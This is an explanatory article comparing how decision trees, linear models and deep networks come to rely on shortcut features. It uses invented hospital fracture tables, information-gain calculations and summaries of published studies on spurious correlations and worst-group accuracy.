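# Do simple interpretable models rely less on shortcut features than deep networks?

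## What is a shortcut feature, and what would make one model less exposed to it than another?

A machine learning model learns to predict a label, such as a diagnosis, from the input features of past examples, called training data. A *shortcut feature* is an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. A *core feature* predicts the label in both settings. A model that depends on a shortcut feature can score well in development and then fail in use.

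Most research on shortcuts concerns deep networks, the many-layered models behind image recognition and chatbots. One suggested remedy is a model whose whole decision rule a person can read, such as a shallow decision tree or a weighted sum of a few measurements. Some researchers expect such models to depend less on shortcuts, while others expect them to depend on them more, since a shortcut is often the simplest rule that fits the data. The disagreement is partly about what "depend" means, and experiments that seem to conflict sometimes measure different things.

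*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term "shortcut learning" for failures that researchers had previously studied under separate names, such as dataset bias. In its toy demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network learned to use location, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than random guessing when location no longer indicated the shape.

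### Twenty patients and two scanners

*Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example, based on about 23,500 radiographs from a New York hospital system. The researchers ran each image through a deep network and fitted a simple classifier to its output. The classifier predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.78, meaning that it ranked a random fracture above a random non-fracture 78% of the time (0.5 is chance). The same method identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00. Records of the hospital's process, such as the department and the scanner, predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. One plausible reason is that staff send patients with different symptoms to different machines. The researchers then built a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on both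 medical and process variables, and the image model's AUC on that set was 0.52.

An invented table of twenty patients has the same structure. "Fracture line" means that software marked a visible break on the image, and the software is correct for 80% of patients.

| Scanner | Fracture line marked | Patients with a fracture | Patients without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (emergency) | yes | 7 | 0 |
| A (emergency) | no | 2 | 1 |
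| B (outpatient) | yes | 1 | 2 |
| B (outpatient) | no | 0 | 7 |

Predicting from the scanner alone gives the right answer for 18 of the 20 patients, and predicting from the fracture line alone gives it for 16. At another hospital, where both scanners serve everyone, the scanner no longer helps predict the answer, but the fracture line works as well as before. The scanner is therefore the shortcut feature, and the fracture line is the core feature. With only these two columns, no model can exceed 90% accuracy on the table, and the only rule that reaches 90% ignores the fracture line. A tree and a deep network that both fit the table as well as possible will therefore make identical predictions. If simple and deep models differ in their exposure to shortcuts, the difference must come from something this table lacks, such as a core feature that is hard to compute or a raw image from which the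 model must extract both features.

Definitions vary, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) states that the field still has no agreed formal one. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) offer a usable definition in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*. During training, the spurious part of the input carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. The scanner fits this definition. Among the ten patients with no line marked, two of the three on scanner A had a fracture and none of the seven on scanner B did.

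Shortcuts differ from two other kinds of feature that resemble them. An uninformative feature does not predict the label even in the training data. In the stars-and-moons pictures, for example, the presence of a white pixel is uninformative because both classes have white pixels. An overfitting feature, such as a patient number, fits the training records but fails on new records from the same hospital. Ordinary testing on held-out data from the same source catches both kinds, but it cannot catch a shortcut because those data contain the same shortcut.

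Leakage is harder to separate from shortcuts. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) uses the term for spurious relationships that arise from how researchers collect, sample or process data, and that inflate a model's measured performance. Some leakage is purely a fault of testing, as when the same patient's images are in both the training and the test set. A clean split removes this kind of leakage but not a shortcut. However, the paper's taxonomy also includes illegitimate features, such as the use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure. That feature is a shortcut by the definition used here, since a new patient without a diagnosis will not yet be taking the drugs.

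A feature can be non-causal without being a shortcut. Bruising does not cause a fracture, but it accompanies fractures at any hospital, so a model may safely use it. Whether a feature is a shortcut depends largely on what the model is for. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) discusses a well-known set of photographs in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The background is spurious if the task is to recognise the bird, and the roles reverse if the task is to recognise the habitat. Badgeley and colleagues similarly argue that a fracture-detection system working alone in one hospital can benefit from process information, but that a radiologist who already knows the patient came in after a fall will count that fact twice if they treat the software's score as independent evidence.

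### How the models learn

A decision tree predicts by applying a sequence of tests, usually each on one feature, until it reaches a leaf that holds a predicted label. The learning algorithm starts with all the training records in one group, tries every available test, and splits the group using the test that leaves the labels least mixed. It repeats this inside each new group until all the records in a group have the same label or the algorithm reaches some limit. *Induction of Decision Trees* (Quinlan, 1986) described ID3, an influential early system of this kind.

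"Mixed" needs a measure, which the field calls impurity. A common one is entropy:

H(S) = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of records in group S that have label k. An even split between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit and a pure group has 0. (Another common measure, Gini impurity, is 1 − Σₖ pₖ² and behaves much the same.) The information gain of a test on feature A is the entropy before the test minus the average entropy after it, with each resulting group Sᵥ weighted by its size:

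Gain(S, A) = H(S) − Σᵥ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) · H(Sᵥ)

In the hospital table, ten patients have fractures and ten do not, so the starting entropy is 1 bit. Splitting by scanner gives two groups, each divided nine to one, with entropy 0.47, for a gain of 0.53 bits. Splitting by fracture line gives two groups, each divided eight to two, with entropy 0.72, for a gain of 0.28 bits. The algorithm therefore puts the scanner at the top of the tree. If a second level is allowed, it tests the fracture line on both branches because that makes the groups purer. No prediction changes, because most patients on scanner A have a fracture whether or not the software marked a line, and most on scanner B do not. A core feature can thus appear in a tree without affecting any diagnosis.

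This procedure is greedy, meaning that it takes the best next test and never reconsiders. *Decision Trees*, a guide to the software library scikit-learn, explains that finding the best possible tree is an NP-complete problem, too slow to solve exactly at scale. A greedy algorithm can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose the label is "yes" when exactly one of two balanced, independent features is present (the XOR pattern). Each feature alone then has an information gain of zero, so the algorithm has no reason to test either, while even a weak shortcut has a positive gain. Information gain also favours columns with many distinct values. A column of patient numbers would divide the table into twenty pure groups and have the maximum gain of 1 bit. Programmers limit such behaviour by capping the tree's depth (the number of tests on its longest path), pruning branches afterwards,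 or adjusting the gain for the number of groups a test creates.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error, often with a penalty that pushes many of them to zero. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, each grown on a random resample of the records with a random choice of features at each split. A deep network passes the input through layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step after each, and training repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce error. Unlike the other two, a deep network can build its own features from raw pixels or bytes. Which features it builds depends partly on how easily it can extract them from the input.

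People often call every model in this list except the deep network "simple", but the word can refer to two properties that vary separately, capacity and interpretability. Capacity is the range of functions a model can represent. Interpretability here means that a person can read the whole decision rule. A random forest is shallow in the machine-learning sense because it has no stacked layers, but nobody can read five hundred trees as one rule. A deep tree over the raw bytes of network traffic, a field whose shortcut problems *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) investigates, consists of tests like "byte 37 is greater than 112". Each test is clear, but the tree as a whole is close to meaningless. The hip-fracture classifier was a linear model with just ten inputs, but those inputs were mathematical summaries of 2,048 network outputs, so a radiologist can learn nothing from its ten weights.

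A single decision tree does not necessarily have low capacity either, because a tree that grows without limits can memorise individual records. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) copied a share of the evaluation records into the training data and measured how much this inflated the scores of six algorithms. With 10% duplicates, the single decision tree gained the most by a standardised measure, ahead of random forests and boosted trees, while logistic regression and naive Bayes gained the least. Claims about how prone trees are to shortcuts therefore need to specify how deep the trees are.

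### Three meanings of "less exposed"

One model can be less exposed to a shortcut than another in three senses. It may have lower *reliance*, meaning that its predictions depend less on the shortcut feature. It may lose less accuracy when the shortcut fails. Or its reliance may be easier to see, so that someone has a chance to correct it before it does harm.

A model's reliance on a shortcut, how visible that reliance is, and how much accuracy the model loses at a new hospital can vary independently. A one-test tree that predicts a fracture for scanner A and no fracture for scanner B relies on the shortcut completely, and anyone who reads the tree can see that. If it is right for 90% of patients at the original hospital, it loses 20 percentage points at a hospital where the scanner gives the right answer for 70%, and 40 at one where the scanner is uninformative, even though its reliance is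 the same at both. A model that guesses at random doesn't rely on the shortcut and has no accuracy to lose, but it is useless for diagnosis. Advocates of readable models sometimes mean only that reliance is easier to see in them, and evidence for that doesn't show that these models are more robust.

### Four ways to measure exposure

Researchers have four main ways to measure this. They give quite different impressions of the same two rules when we apply them to the invented hospital, treating it as a large population with the same proportions.

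| Test | Rule that follows the scanner | Rule that follows the fracture line |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out patients | 90% | 80% |
| Scanner column scrambled, rule unchanged | 50% | 80% |
| Scanner column removed, new model trained | 80% | 80% |
| New hospital, scanner unrelated to fracture | 50% | 80% |
| Worst group by scanner and diagnosis | 0% | 78% |

*Occlusion at test time* keeps the trained model fixed and hides one feature by zeroing, randomising or shuffling it. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines "model reliance" as the model's expected loss with the feature scrambled divided by its expected loss with the feature intact. A value of 1 means no reliance. The scanner rule's error rises from 10% to 50% when the scanner feature is scrambled, so its reliance on the scanner is 5. Of the four measurements, this one measures reliance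 most directly.

The weakness of an occlusion test is that shuffling a feature creates records that could never exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a medical model that has to make predictions for pregnant men. In their simulation, five features contributed equally to the outcome, and two of them were strongly correlated. Shuffling made the correlated pair look more important than the other three in random forests and neural networks, while linear models kept the correct ranking. An occlusion test can therefore bias a comparison between simple and deep models by overstating a flexible model's reliance on a feature while measuring a linear model's correctly. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes shuffles that stay closer to realistic values.

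*Removal followed by retraining* avoids impossible records by deleting the feature from the data and training a new model. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a large collection of photographs. A network trained on intact photographs scored 0.5% on the blanked ones, while a network trained afresh on blanked photographs scored 63.5%. The original network had scored 76.7% on intact photographs. Since the information was still largely there in the blanked images, most of the drop without retraining came from how unfamiliar they were to the network.

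But retraining measures how replaceable a feature's information is. Because it compares two models, it does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature, as Fisher and colleagues point out. In the hospital example, the original rule depended entirely on the scanner, yet performance falls by only 10 points when the scanner is removed, because the fracture line replaces much of the scanner's information. If the data also included a column for the department that always matched the scanner, removing the scanner would not lower performance. A feature can therefore score low on this test even when the model relies on it entirely. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the results partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the model's quality.

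A *shifted test* uses data in which the shortcut's link to the label is weaker, absent or reversed. It directly measures how much performance the model loses, which is usually what people care about. But it reveals only the shortcuts whose link to the label it changes. When Badgeley and colleagues matched their test patients on age and sex alone, the AUC fell only from 0.77 to 0.76. It fell to 0.67 when they also matched on symptoms and other patient data, and to chance only when they matched on the hospital's process variables too. A researcher who had stopped at age and sex would have judged the model sound. A shifted test can also suggest a shortcut where there is none. A new hospital differs from the old one in many ways, so accuracy may fall there because of unfamiliar patients or poorer images.

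*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group of test cases where it does worst. Measuring it requires no new data, only dividing the test set into groups, here by scanner and diagnosis. The worst group is often the one where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) describes the typical pattern, in which a model is accurate on average but no better than guessing where the spurious correlation is missing or reversed. The scanner rule is right for 90% of patients but wrong about every fracture scanned on scanner B. Someone must already suspect the shortcut to define the groups, and the groups that reveal it are small. The original table has only one patient with a fracture scanned on scanner B.

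### What a fair comparison needs

Both models should receive the same inputs. If a tree gets twenty columns that an expert chose and a network gets raw data, the expert may have removed the shortcut before any learning began. Differences in data and preparation can easily outweigh differences between kinds of model. For example, two deep-learning systems for hip fractures gave opposite results on Badgeley and colleagues' matching test. The earlier system's AUC stayed at 0.99. It came from an Australian hospital with fewer variables to match on and weaker links between those variables and fracture, and it zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution.

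The models also need comparable tuning. Roth found that choosing among model configurations by their test scores inflated AUC by 0.04 on average, so a team that tries fifty versions of one model and one version of the other gives the first an unfair advantage. Leakage can also create a false difference. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined twelve studies that predicted civil wars. The four that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression all contained leakage. After correction, the advantage disappeared in three and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

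Finally, a comparison should report both the accuracy under the shift and the drop from ordinary conditions. Tanaka and colleagues trained models to predict which of two optimisation algorithms would do better on a given mathematical problem. They then tested the models on problems distorted in a way that changed many of the input features but, by design, left the algorithms' performance unchanged. The model with all the features had an R² (the share of variation that a model explains) of 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the distorted ones. A model restricted to features that the distortion could not affect scored 0.45 on both. In this case the model with the smaller drop was also more accurate under the shift, but that will not always happen. If the full model had fallen only to 0.60, it would have been the better one to use despite its larger drop.

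## Why might a deep network rely on shortcuts that a simple model leaves alone?

In the twenty-patient table, the scanner has its own column, so a tree can use it as easily as a deep network can. Many shortcuts are harder to extract, and some exist only as a combination of fields or pixels, so only a model that can form the combination can use them. Deep networks also tend to favour features that are easy to extract, sometimes over better predictors, and very large networks can memorise the training cases that a shortcut gets wrong. These are the main reasons to expect a simple model to rely less on shortcuts, though all of them have limits.

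### Shortcuts that combine several fields

Suppose a hospital has two scanning rooms. During the day, staff send emergency patients to room 1 and outpatients to room 2, and at night they swap the rooms. Every emergency patient has a fracture and no outpatient does. As before, software marks visible fracture lines and is correct for 80% of patients.

| Room | Shift | Patients with a fracture | Patients without | Fracture line marked |
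|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | Night | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | Day | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | Night | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Half of the patients in each room have a fracture, and so do half of the patients in each shift, so neither room nor shift predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. This is the XOR pattern with the labels reversed, which researchers also call *parity*.

A greedy tree tests the fracture line first because its information gain is 0.28 bits, while the room and the shift each have zero gain. Among the 20 patients with a marked line, each room and each shift has eight patients with a fracture and two without. The room and the shift therefore still have zero gain, as they do among the unmarked patients, so the tree stops after one test. It is right for 80% of patients both here and at a hospital that assigns rooms differently.

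A network needs only two hidden units to fit the training data perfectly. Let r be 1 for room 2 and 0 for room 1, and let s be 1 for night and 0 for day. One unit computes max(0, r − s), the other computes max(0, s − r), and the output is 1 minus their sum. In the training data, the output is 1 for every patient with a fracture and 0 for everyone else. At a hospital where room and shift have nothing to do with fractures, this network is right half the time, 30 percentage points worse than the tree.

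A tree can still learn the shortcut, however. If an analyst adds a column that already combines room and shift, its gain is 1 bit and the tree will test it first. The separate gains for room and shift are zero only because the table is perfectly balanced. In real data, chance gives the room a tiny positive gain, and once a tree has split on the room, the shift separates the patients completely. A tree without a depth limit can therefore find the pattern by accident, especially if there are few other irrelevant columns it could split on instead.

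Exact parity is probably rare, but images often contain shortcuts that no single pixel reveals. The deep network in the hip-fracture study could identify the scanner model almost perfectly, although no one pixel records it. A shallow tree that tests single pixels would probably avoid this shortcut because it couldn't detect the scanner, but it would probably miss the fracture too, which would make it a poor diagnostic tool.

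### Features that are easy to extract

A network can rely too much on a shortcut even when a better core feature is present in an equally simple form. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains this by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, which is how often it indicates the correct label, from its *availability*, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

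For each training example, the researchers drew two numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it less often. They then spread both numbers across 100 input columns:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Here z_s and z_c are the shortcut and core numbers, w_s and w_c are random directions in the 100-column space, and α_s and α_c are amplification factors. Raising α_s relative to α_c makes the shortcut more available but no more predictive.

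Even the best possible classifier makes some use of the shortcut in these data, because the shortcut adds a little information. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined *shortcut bias* by comparison with that classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

To measure reliance, the researchers fed the model 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers and compared how closely its decisions followed the sign of the shortcut with how closely they followed the sign of the core feature. The score runs from −1 for a model that uses only the core feature to +1 for one that uses only the shortcut. With a shortcut of predictivity 0.85 and the correlation the researchers chose, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times as much weight as the shortcut.

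When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was the worse predictor. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85, against 0.90 for the other feature, and was amplified 64-fold, the networks had a clear shortcut bias, which grew with more layers. Linear models had almost none. A single hidden layer could create the bias if it included a nonlinear step such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

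Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. A very wide network behaves like a kernel method, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to each training example. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) is the measure of similarity that a given network architecture implies. For a linear network it is an ordinary dot product, and the researchers proved that the learned function is then equally sensitive to the availability of both features, whatever their amplification. For a ReLU network, the first difference in sensitivity has the same sign as

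a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²

where a is a feature's amplification and μ is a measure of its strength as a predictor. A weak predictor can therefore dominate if its amplification is large enough. The proof covers two-layer networks, assumes tightly clustered data and approximates the ReLU kernel with a simpler function. It is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

The pattern also appeared in images. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much further than a statistically optimal classifier's would. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or removed the background's colour.

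This is good evidence that nonlinearity can add to a model's reliance on shortcuts, but "unbiased" here means only that a model relies on the shortcut as much as the training data justify. The scanner rule is the most accurate for the twenty-patient table, so its shortcut bias is zero even though it fails at the next hospital.

The study did not test trees, and its result applies to them only in part. Rescaling a column does not affect an axis-aligned tree, which tests one column at a time. If a column's values become 64 times larger, so does the threshold, and the same patients fall on each side of it. Suppose the core feature and the shortcut are separate yes-or-no columns with predictivities of 0.90 and 0.85. Their information gains are 0.53 and 0.39 bits whatever the units, so the tree tests the core feature first. If the two features make errors independently, a later test on the shortcut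 will not change any prediction, because the core feature is more likely to be right whenever they disagree.

In Hermann and colleagues' data, however, every column mixes the two features. For example, two columns might contain 64s + c and 64s − c, where s is the shortcut and c is the core feature. Each column is almost a copy of the shortcut, so a tree that splits on either one is in effect splitting on the shortcut. A tree would therefore probably rely heavily on the shortcut in these data, perhaps more than the networks did. A linear model can recover the core feature by subtracting one column from the other. Trees have an advantage when someone has already put the core feature in its own column.

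### The order in which a network learns

Availability also affects how quickly a network learns a feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed this by breaking down a network's output into the kernel's eigenfunctions, which are independent patterns across the data. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its learning speed. With a learning rate η, the remaining error on a pattern after time t is proportional to

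e^(−ηλt)

If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network will have removed more than 99% of the error on the faster pattern by the time it has removed 39% of the error on the slower one.

Lim and colleagues modelled the training data as clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the shortcut attribute. They proved that patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut sooner. The shortcut also keeps more influence at the end of training. In the simplest case, the final weight on a cluster's pattern is

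w = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47, while one with 5% gets 0.09. If the clusters had no internal variance, both weights would be 1. In experiments with ReLU networks and ResNet-18 on image datasets, shortcut labels likewise had lower predictive power but higher availability.

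The proofs concern linear networks, but they are consistent with the finding that linear models have almost no shortcut bias, because the two results measure different things. Lim and colleagues derived the final weights from the best linear fit to the training data, so the weights reflect the reliance that those data justify. Ordinary linear regression on the same data would give the same answer. A linear model can therefore avoid the extra bias of a nonlinear network and still depend heavily on a shortcut that most training examples share.

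*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* analyses how two features compete in a two-layer nonlinear (ReLU) network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly adjusts the weights using small batches of examples. The correct label depends on the XOR of two inputs, and a third input is a shortcut that matches the label in almost every training case.

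At first, the network can learn very little from the XOR pair, for the same reason that the pair gives a greedy tree no information gain. A tree can get past this only by luck. A network's random starting weights lean slightly towards some combinations of inputs, and training can amplify that lean. But the initial training signal for the shortcut is stronger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of inputs, and the shortcut's weight grows exponentially. Once the network classifies most examples confidently, those examples no longer change its weights, and the exceptions are too rare for it to learn the XOR rule from them. Its accuracy approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it does not.

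This outcome requires the shortcut to be almost perfect. In simulations with more exceptions, the network learned the XOR rule later in training, in separate neurons, without losing the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives an idealised calculation for a single neuron, in which the XOR feature grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is now the share of exceptions. The rate is about 0.44 when 20% of cases are exceptions and 0.09 when 1% are.

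A greedy tree would do no better on this task, since it would split on the shortcut too. But training works the same way whichever feature a researcher calls the shortcut, so the result also applies to the hospital with two rooms, where the simple feature is the fracture line and the combination is the shortcut. If the software that marks fractures were nearly perfect, a network might never learn the room rota. But the software is wrong for 20% of patients, so a network that uses only the fracture line still has errors to reduce, and the rota explains all of them.

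A network's design and training also affect how much it relies on shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* reports that a network trained on handwritten digits, whose colour matched the label in most training images, learned the colour quickly and came to rely mainly on shape only later. Smaller batches reduced the shortcut bias, and random noise in the images increased it. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) used collages of digits and photographs and found that changing the network's activation function, its nonlinear step, shifted its reliance from one part of the collage to the other. SGD therefore doesn't inevitably produce a preference for simple features, although with enough training these networks still came to rely mainly on them.

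*Neural Networks Are Implicit Decision Trees* (Du, 2023) shows how strong that preference can be. Du attached a handwritten digit to each training photograph, using 1 for automobiles and cats and 2 for dogs and trucks. The label was always the object in the photograph, so the photograph alone determined the answer, while the digit only narrowed it down to two classes. Du then tested a ResNet-18 on every combination of digit and object.

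The network used the digit first, classifying 99.7% of the test images with a digit 1 as an automobile or a cat, and 99% of the dogs with a digit 1 as cats. Its accuracy was 49%, against 88% for a network trained on the photographs alone. It had learned something about the photographs, since it confused animals with vehicles only about 3% of the time, but it used what it had learned only to choose between the two classes that the digit allowed. When Du reversed the arrangement so that the digit determined the label, the network used the digit and was highly accurate. In both cases it used the simpler feature first, whether or not that feature was the better predictor. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) similarly found that networks relied almost exclusively on a misleading feature when it was as simple as background brightness.

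A decision tree instead chooses features by information gain, which can protect it from shortcuts. Suppose Du's data were a table with one column for the digit and one for the object in the photograph. Four equally common classes have an entropy of 2 bits. The object column removes all 2 bits and the digit column removes only 1, so a tree like Quinlan's ID3, which makes a branch for every value of a column, would split on the object and never use the digit.

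Many tree programs allow only yes-or-no tests, which can change the result. "Is it a cat?" has a gain of 0.81 bits, while "Is the digit 1?" has a gain of 1 bit, so such a tree would start with the digit and then make the same kind of error as the network. Choosing tests by predictive power helps only if a single test can capture enough of the core feature. The comparison also assumes that someone has already identified the object in each photograph, which is the hard part of the task.

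### Large networks and memorised exceptions

A model with enough capacity can follow a shortcut and memorise the training cases where the shortcut fails. In the twenty-patient table, the scanner rule has two exceptions and the fracture-line rule has four, so a network that can memorise individual patients has fewer to memorise for a perfect training score if it uses the scanner rule. A small model cannot memorise the exceptions, so it keeps getting them wrong, and those errors can push it towards a different rule.

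Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) tested this idea in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. An overparameterized model is larger than it needs to be to fit its training data perfectly. The researchers used the waterbird photographs and CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour correlates with gender. They also simulated 3,000 examples in which the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time and was much less noisy than the core feature. In each case they gave the rare groups, such as blond men, extra weight during training so that every group counted equally.

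| Data | Worst-group error, best small model | Worst-group error, overparameterised models |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Simulation | 28.5% | About 55% |

The larger models had lower average error but did much worse on the rare groups, even though they classified every training example from those groups correctly. In the simulation, either replacing the shortcut with noise or making the groups equally common removed this disadvantage, which supports the memorisation explanation. Discarding most of the common cases also helped. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

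However, the advantage of small models depended on giving rare groups extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues found that without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. Researchers can add that weight only if they already know what the shortcut is. The small models were also far from readable. The one for CelebA was a very narrow ten-layer image network, and the one for Waterbirds used 90 random combinations of another network's outputs.

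Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied the more common case where the groups are unlabelled. They trained image and language networks of various depths and widths without giving rare groups extra weight. Larger networks did not do worse on the worst group in any setting they tested. Size made little difference for networks that started from random weights. Among *pretrained* networks, which had already learned from another large dataset, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. On Waterbirds, replacing an 18-layer pretrained network with a 152-layer one cut worst-group error by about 18%.

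The two studies used different training methods, so their findings are compatible. Together they suggest that size is harmful mainly when training gives extra weight to rare groups and the model can fit those groups by memorising them. Pham and colleagues also show that a large network can have an advantage that a small one lacks, because pretraining may have made the core feature easier to extract.

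More recent work supports parts of both positions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) analyzes ordinary training mathematically. In its model, the label depends only on the core features, plus noise, and the spurious features predict the label only because they correlate with the core ones. Bombari and Mondelli measure reliance on the spurious features by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one and checking whether the output still tracks the original label. For example, a truck might replace a boat against the same blue background.

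Plain linear regression, with more records than features, does not on average learn to rely on a spurious correlation. Adding a ridge penalty, which shrinks the weights, creates some reliance. With enough data, the penalty that minimises in-distribution error lies in the range where reliance is positive and still rises with the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very large random features model, a simplified stand-in for a neural network, behaves like linear regression with a penalty even if its designer adds none. It therefore learns to rely on a spurious correlation when plain linear regression would not.

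This argument for the simple model is rigorous, but it covers few practical cases. People who fit linear models to many features usually do add a penalty. The proof also assumes that the shortcut adds no information about the label beyond the core features. The scanner in the twenty-patient table does add information, so even plain linear regression would use it. The result is consistent with Pham and colleagues' finding about networks without pretraining. When the designer adds no penalty, the built-in penalty does not depend on the number of parameters, so making an already very large model larger should do no further harm.

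The broadest recent test covers vision-language models, which learn to match images with text. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) evaluated 194 of them without further training. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, the rank correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between model size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on CelebA, which has one shortcut, and 0.05 on UrbanCars, where models must distinguish city cars from country cars and both the background and a nearby object can mislead.

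Some of these correlations could reflect differences in training data, so the researchers also compared models that differed only in size. On average, scaling up raised ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 percentage points but lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.6 points on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results included large changes in both directions, with 12 improvements and 13 declines. In one model family, worst-group accuracy fell from 82% to 34% and then rose to 50% as the models grew. These results are too erratic to show that smaller models are safer, but they do show that scaling up alone does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy. The amount of training data predicted worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars better than size did, with a correlation of 0.41.

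The smallest model that Sarridis and colleagues tested had 63 million parameters, so their results provide little evidence about models that a person could read. Making a network much smaller than that can also increase its reliance on a shortcut. In a parity task in *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), some one-layer networks followed the shortcut so completely that they were right only 4% of the time when it indicated the wrong answer. Networks with more layers avoided this failure.

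## When does a simple model rely on a shortcut more?

A shallow tree misses the room-and-shift shortcut in the previous example because it cannot combine the two columns. The same limit is a disadvantage when the shortcut is a single column and the core evidence is spread across several. A model limited to one or two features will then use the shortcut, while a larger model can combine enough core evidence to outweigh it.

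### One shortcut against three core features

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a fracture. In the training data, the scanner used matches the diagnosis (scanner A for a fracture, scanner B for none) for 95% of patients, but when the model is in use, it matches for only 50%. Three other features are signs of a fracture on the image, such as a visible break, and each matches the diagnosis for 90% of patients in both settings. All four features are independent given the diagnosis, so an error in one doesn't make an error in another more likely.

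A greedy tree tests the scanner first, because the scanner's information gain is 0.71 bits and each sign's is 0.53. It then tests a new sign at each further level. Each leaf's prediction depends on the odds of the diagnosis, and the scanner multiplies the odds of the diagnosis it points to by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Each sign multiplies the odds of the diagnosis that sign points to by 0.90/0.10 = 9.

At depth 1 the tree uses only the scanner, so it scores 95% in training and 50% in use. At depth 2 it also uses one sign, but when that sign contradicts the scanner, the odds still favour the scanner by 19 to 9, so the tree's predictions and scores stay the same.

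At depth 3, two signs that agree can overrule the scanner by 81 to 19. The tree therefore follows the signs when they agree and the scanner when they don't. Both signs are right for 81% of patients and both are wrong for 1%, which leaves 18% for the scanner to decide:

training: 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.95 = 0.981

in use: 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 0.90

At depth 4, three unanimous signs overrule the scanner easily. But if even one sign sides with the scanner, the pair beats the other two signs by 19 × 9 = 171 to 81. All three signs are right for 72.9% of patients and all are wrong for 0.1%, so the scanner now decides the other 27%:

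training: 0.729 + 0.27 × 0.95 = 0.9855

in use: 0.729 + 0.27 × 0.50 = 0.864

A majority vote of the three signs is right when at least two of the signs are right, which happens for 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of patients in both settings.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Accuracy in use | Share of patients for whom the scanner decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of depth 1 | 95% | 50% | 100% |
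| Tree of depth 2 | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 98.1% | 90% | 18% |
| Tree of depth 4 | 98.55% | 86.4% | 27% |
| Majority vote of the signs | 97.2% | 97.2% | 0% |

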